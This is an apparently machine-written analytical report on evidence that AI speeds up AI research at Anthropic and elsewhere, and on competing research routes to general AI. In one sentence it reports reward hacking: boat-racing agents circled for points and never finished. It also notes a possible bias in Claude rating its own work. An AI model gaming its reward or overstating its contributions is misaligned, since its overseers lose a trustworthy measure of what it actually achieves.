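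In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its acceleration was below a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but this cannot be distinguished from 2 if the uncertainty is as wide as METR's later interval.

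Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's assessment came out. Zinner (2026), a newsletter article in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the documents for the company's planned stock market listing. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two judgements can both be right, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected progress.

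Expectations should count for a good reason: a new model's test scores reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waits for them may respond too late. Anthropic had already admitted in an earlier version of the investor documents that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models.

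METR's findings surprised some specialists more than others. Ajeya Cotra, who made the evolution estimate and now works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. thezvi was mainly surprised by other people's surprise, since the companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months.

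### What the laboratories and their staff report

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads", a level of autonomy at which Claude still works under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in how Claude judges its own contributions would affect the result.

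Claude's share of the work could also rise quickly without research speeding up as much, because bottlenecks such as people's decisions or the supply of chips could still limit its pace.

OpenAI measures its progress by the kind of task its system can do. *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The milestone describes the system's ability and doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

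Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

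The two figures need not conflict. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a twelvefold gain in its productivity multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. But this agreement depends on how accurate the polls are.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a claim of fourfold productivity from AI would be strong. On a straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, whether they were coding, writing, thinking or in meetings. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

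People can also confuse working faster with producing more value. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, and the median reported change was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work. An engineer who writes three reports in the time one used to take has tripled her speed, but the two extra reports may be worth little. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

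Code output can be measured without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple version of the argument, coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else has two thirds, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2.

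Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the simple calculation gives 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Judging the finished research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry a research project through to a worthwhile result. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar result.

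The questions came from unpublished work, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers. The researchers also knew the problems well enough not to be misled by a convincing presentation, although they may have preferred their own approach. The main weakness is the small number of cases. Agents that could produce acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time.

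The rejections are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, where people chose most of the questions and judged the results while AI did much of the work in between. A company can speed up considerably with agents that are good engineers and poor scientists. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that such a company could soon remove its scientists and keep the same pace. The agents in the study are older than the unreleased models METR examined, so the gap between engineering and scientific ability may have narrowed since.

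Public records of discoveries provide a check on benchmarks from outside the laboratories. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined these records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Discoveries are closer to the purpose of research than test scores are, but their number also depends on how many people are looking. For example, the number of software flaws found could double because twice as many people searched for them, even if AI helped none of them.

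Such records also lag behind work inside the laboratories, because people outside can use only released models and need time to produce and publish a result. The rate of public discoveries could therefore stay steady even if work inside Anthropic were speeding up. A clear rise across all three fields would be harder to attribute to better training on benchmarks.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining

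A company whose progress has doubled in speed may speed up further or slow down again. Suppose it stops hiring staff and buying chips, and research problems get 20 per cent harder every year. Progress will slow if AI has doubled productivity once and adds nothing more, but it will speed up if better AI keeps raising productivity by 30 per cent a year.

| Years after the freeze | Pace with a single doubling | Pace with continuing gains |
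|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 2.54 |

An evaluator would see no difference between the two companies at the start. Only the second has self-sustaining acceleration, and showing this takes at least a year or two of measurements.

Anthropic's staff and hardware were still growing during the period that METR studied, and rising sales can pay for more of both. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a larger share of the total. Anthropic's safety threshold can be met while staff and hardware grow, because it depends on whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. AI could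 cause much of it even if the company still needed new chips to keep going.

In the rough calculation above, a halt in the growth of training compute would remove 9 of the 29 points a year, leaving 20, which is still faster than the old pace of 15. Later progress would depend on whether AI could keep finding improvements with the experiments that existing chips could run. The straight line that METR fitted to the scores since October 2025 does not show whether it could, because the line gives one average slope for the whole year.

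The November figures also do little to change the earlier estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that productivity rose by 9 per cent per index point, when about 15 per cent was needed for the loop to sustain itself. The staff polls allow a crude comparison. If the two polls were about four months apart, Anthropic's index would have risen by roughly 10 points between them. Productivity doubled, a gain of about 7 per cent per point; at 15 per cent per point, it would have quadrupled. Counting labour as only a third of research effort reduces the gain to between 2 and 3 per cent per point. However, the indices use different scales, and faster algorithmic progress would lower the threshold, so the comparison does not rule out a loop that is close to sustaining itself.

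A controlled experiment could provide a much better estimate of AI's contribution. Anthropic could form several similar research teams and give each the same chips, the same starting code and three months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The teams would differ only in the AI model they used, with some using the newest and others one from a year ago. The difference in their progress would measure how much the better model contributes.

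To test whether the gains compound, the teams would then train a new model using their improvements, within the same computing budget, and repeat the exercise with that model as the assistant. A pace that kept rising from round to round would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If the second round went no faster than the first, AI would have given research a useful boost, but extending it would still take people and chips. Such a trial would tie up researchers and computers that the company could use to build its next product. Anthropic could use fewer resources by instead publishing its rate of algorithmic improvement each quarter, alongside its staff numbers and research compute. Outsiders could then estimate how much of any further acceleration staff and compute explain.

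## What researchers expect of each route

Anthropic's measurements all concern language models, so they cannot show whether these models will keep improving or whether a different kind of system will overtake them. Researchers disagree about this. In 2025 a survey and an interview study recorded what some of them expected, and several prominent sceptics of scaling have since started companies to pursue the alternatives.

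### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. AAAI asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Seventy-six per cent answered that this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

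Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot), so the 76 per cent may be based on far fewer than 475 people. The figure also combines researchers who think language models need one more idea with researchers who think they are a dead end. The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so if the models of 2027 reached AGI, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether they had been wrong.

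AAAI also asked about artificial evolution, but only as a route to embodied AI. Of the 150 or so people who answered, 35 per cent agreed that it was promising, including 7 per cent who agreed strongly. Only 20 per cent thought that research on embodied AI has to use robots, so most did not rule out simulated worlds.

Many respondents favoured a hybrid. Nearly 62 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic. It is unclear what counts as half of a system's techniques, but these respondents expected far more than pure scaling. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports a similar view from Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and suggests that a language model could propose an answer and a symbolic component could check its logic.

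### Interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in universities. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through recommendations, workshops and papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the sample leans towards people who were already interested in the idea.

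In the study, 23 of the 25 participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research. The other two disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made the stronger claim that all but two said automation could lead to an explosion. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, including at least 14 of the 23 who were comfortable discussing an explosion. Eleven raised limits on compute and five on data.

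Field and colleagues also gave participants a definition that differs from self-sustaining acceleration. It required a process that no longer needs human intervention, but it did not hold the supply of chips constant, so a participant could expect an explosion that depended on continually building new data centres.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers see new models before outsiders do, but their employers benefit from high expectations. Academics described scepticism as part of their culture, and one said talk of an explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.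 The later study by Kirgis and colleagues fits that expectation, since the agents in it were better at engineering than at science.

### How quickly the answers date

The two studies are good evidence that informed researchers disagree, and the interviews explain some of the reasons. They give little basis for judging who is right, partly because the systems changed so soon afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. AAAI's respondents were judging the earlier systems.

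The interviews ended just before October 2025, the starting point for METR's measurement of Anthropic's acceleration. One participant had proposed watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. In polls a year later, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, though METR gave the polls little weight.

In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 64 per cent said that the Global South would get meaningful benefits from AI only if developers moved to methods that need less data, energy and compute. This is the closest a survey has come to repeating the question about routes, but it concerns who can afford AI. An expert could agree and still expect the largest models to keep improving.

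A more useful survey would ask the same people every year to estimate the probability of a measurable outcome. For example, it could ask how likely a model built with that year's methods and a hundred times the compute would be to reach a stated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers could then compare the estimates with the results, and the meaning of "current approaches" could not change unnoticed.

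### Scaling with reinforcement learning

The most confident supporters of the present approach work at the companies that use it. In a May 2025 interview, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued that existing algorithms could automate most office work, given enough of the right data. They think reinforcement learning gives models the practice that text alone cannot. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

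Others expect scaling to need new ideas as well. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers".

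Supporters of scaling can answer that language models may produce the missing ideas themselves. The models would then only need to become good enough at AI research, which is an easier target than AGI. This reply is weaker if generating good ideas is the hardest task for the models, as many of the interviewed researchers expected.

### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", propose a different plan in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that a model cannot gain knowledge that people lack by imitating them. For example, a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world.

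Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and are rewarded according to the results of their actions. An agent that helps someone get fit might learn from that person's heart rate and sleep. If a person instead scores a plan before anyone has tried it, training cannot reward an idea that is better than the person realises. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

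Proofs are an easy case, but in other domains measured rewards can mislead an agent. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count towards the reward, so that training still relies partly on human judgement.

Learning from experience can also take a great deal of it. *Transformer*'s writer qualified to drive after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out the years the human had already spent learning to see and move, but it shows why many researchers want agents to practise in an internal simulation before they act.

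### LeCun: world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He wants agents to plan with world models, a category that includes learned simulators such as Genie 3. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

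LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but it is easy to predict that the tree will still be standing. A model that ignores the leaves can use its capacity for what matters to a plan. Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could move objects it had not seen before, which is promising but a long way from general planning.

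One of LeCun's arguments compares quantities of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the total is:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns the physical world. But bytes are a crude measure, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Children born blind also learn to reason and speak, so vision cannot be essential to intelligence.

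Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models form world models by themselves. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through New York. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but the map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, and closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut one model's accuracy to 67 per cent.

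LeCun's alternative still has the same weakness. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most world models trained without labelled data learn which events occur together but not which events cause others.

### The open-endedness tradition

Researchers who study open-endedness object instead to people choosing the goal in advance. In a 2011 study, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this by evolving simulated robots to get through a maze full of dead ends. When they rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs succeeded, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near it. When they rewarded robots only for ending somewhere new, 39 of 40 succeeded. Stanley and Lehman concluded that the steps towards an ambitious goal often do not resemble it, so a search should collect interesting results without knowing where they will lead.

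Searching for novelty works poorly when there are too many new places to go. After Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, their novelty-based method did little better than the usual one, because the robots could wander off indefinitely. Such a search needs a way to judge which novelties are worth pursuing. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune used a language model for this, since it had learned a sense of what people find interesting from their writing.

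Clune proposed algorithms that generate their own training problems, and Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential to superhuman AI. They object to fixed data and fixed goals, so they need not reject language models.

### The companies betting on alternatives

By 2026 investors were funding several of these views. *Transformer* describes the following companies.

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Reported funding |
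|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human examples | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

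The open-endedness tradition has a company too, Sakana AI in Tokyo, which helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The five companies in the table have raised at least $3.3 billion in total. Bengio and colleagues put announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions, so investors have put roughly a hundredth as much into these alternatives. This funding is weak evidence of what informed people believe. AMI Labs raised its money without plans for revenue, and its chief executive predicted that every company would soon call itself a world model to attract funding.

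There are few results to judge so far. Cao compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely people weave it, and argues that only a system that can revise its own concepts will invent truly new ones. His company's software suggested a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When *Transformer*'s writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had also been publishing on such structures for decades, so the example does not show that the software's symbolic part was necessary.

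### Where the camps share methods

In practice the approaches overlap heavily. Language models now learn by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as Silver's game-playing programs did. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from methods applied after initial training, although more compute in that first stage still helps. In July 2025 the company xAI said its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training.

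World-model researchers have moved towards the approach that worked for language. *World Models* finds that the most capable systems combine training on large amounts of unlabelled data with reinforcement learning or training on examples. Cameron calls today's general-purpose world models roughly equivalent to GPT-2, and *Transformer* predicts that they will need much more data to improve as much as language models have since. It is not yet known whether they follow scaling laws as regular as those for text.

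*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts world models and continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release, as developments of the current approach. If that is right, a researcher can say that scaling is not enough and still expect the leading companies to succeed by adding both. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

Researchers from different camps also collaborate on the question of self-directed growth. Clune co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andrew Barto, who developed a central method of reinforcement learning with Sutton.

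Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much a system should learn from human data, how much it should learn from its own experience, and how much compute to use for each. Silver's company takes the extreme position that a system should learn nothing from human data. AlphaZero showed that this can work for board games with exact rules, but language models learn from human text before they begin reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet trained a comparably general system without human text.
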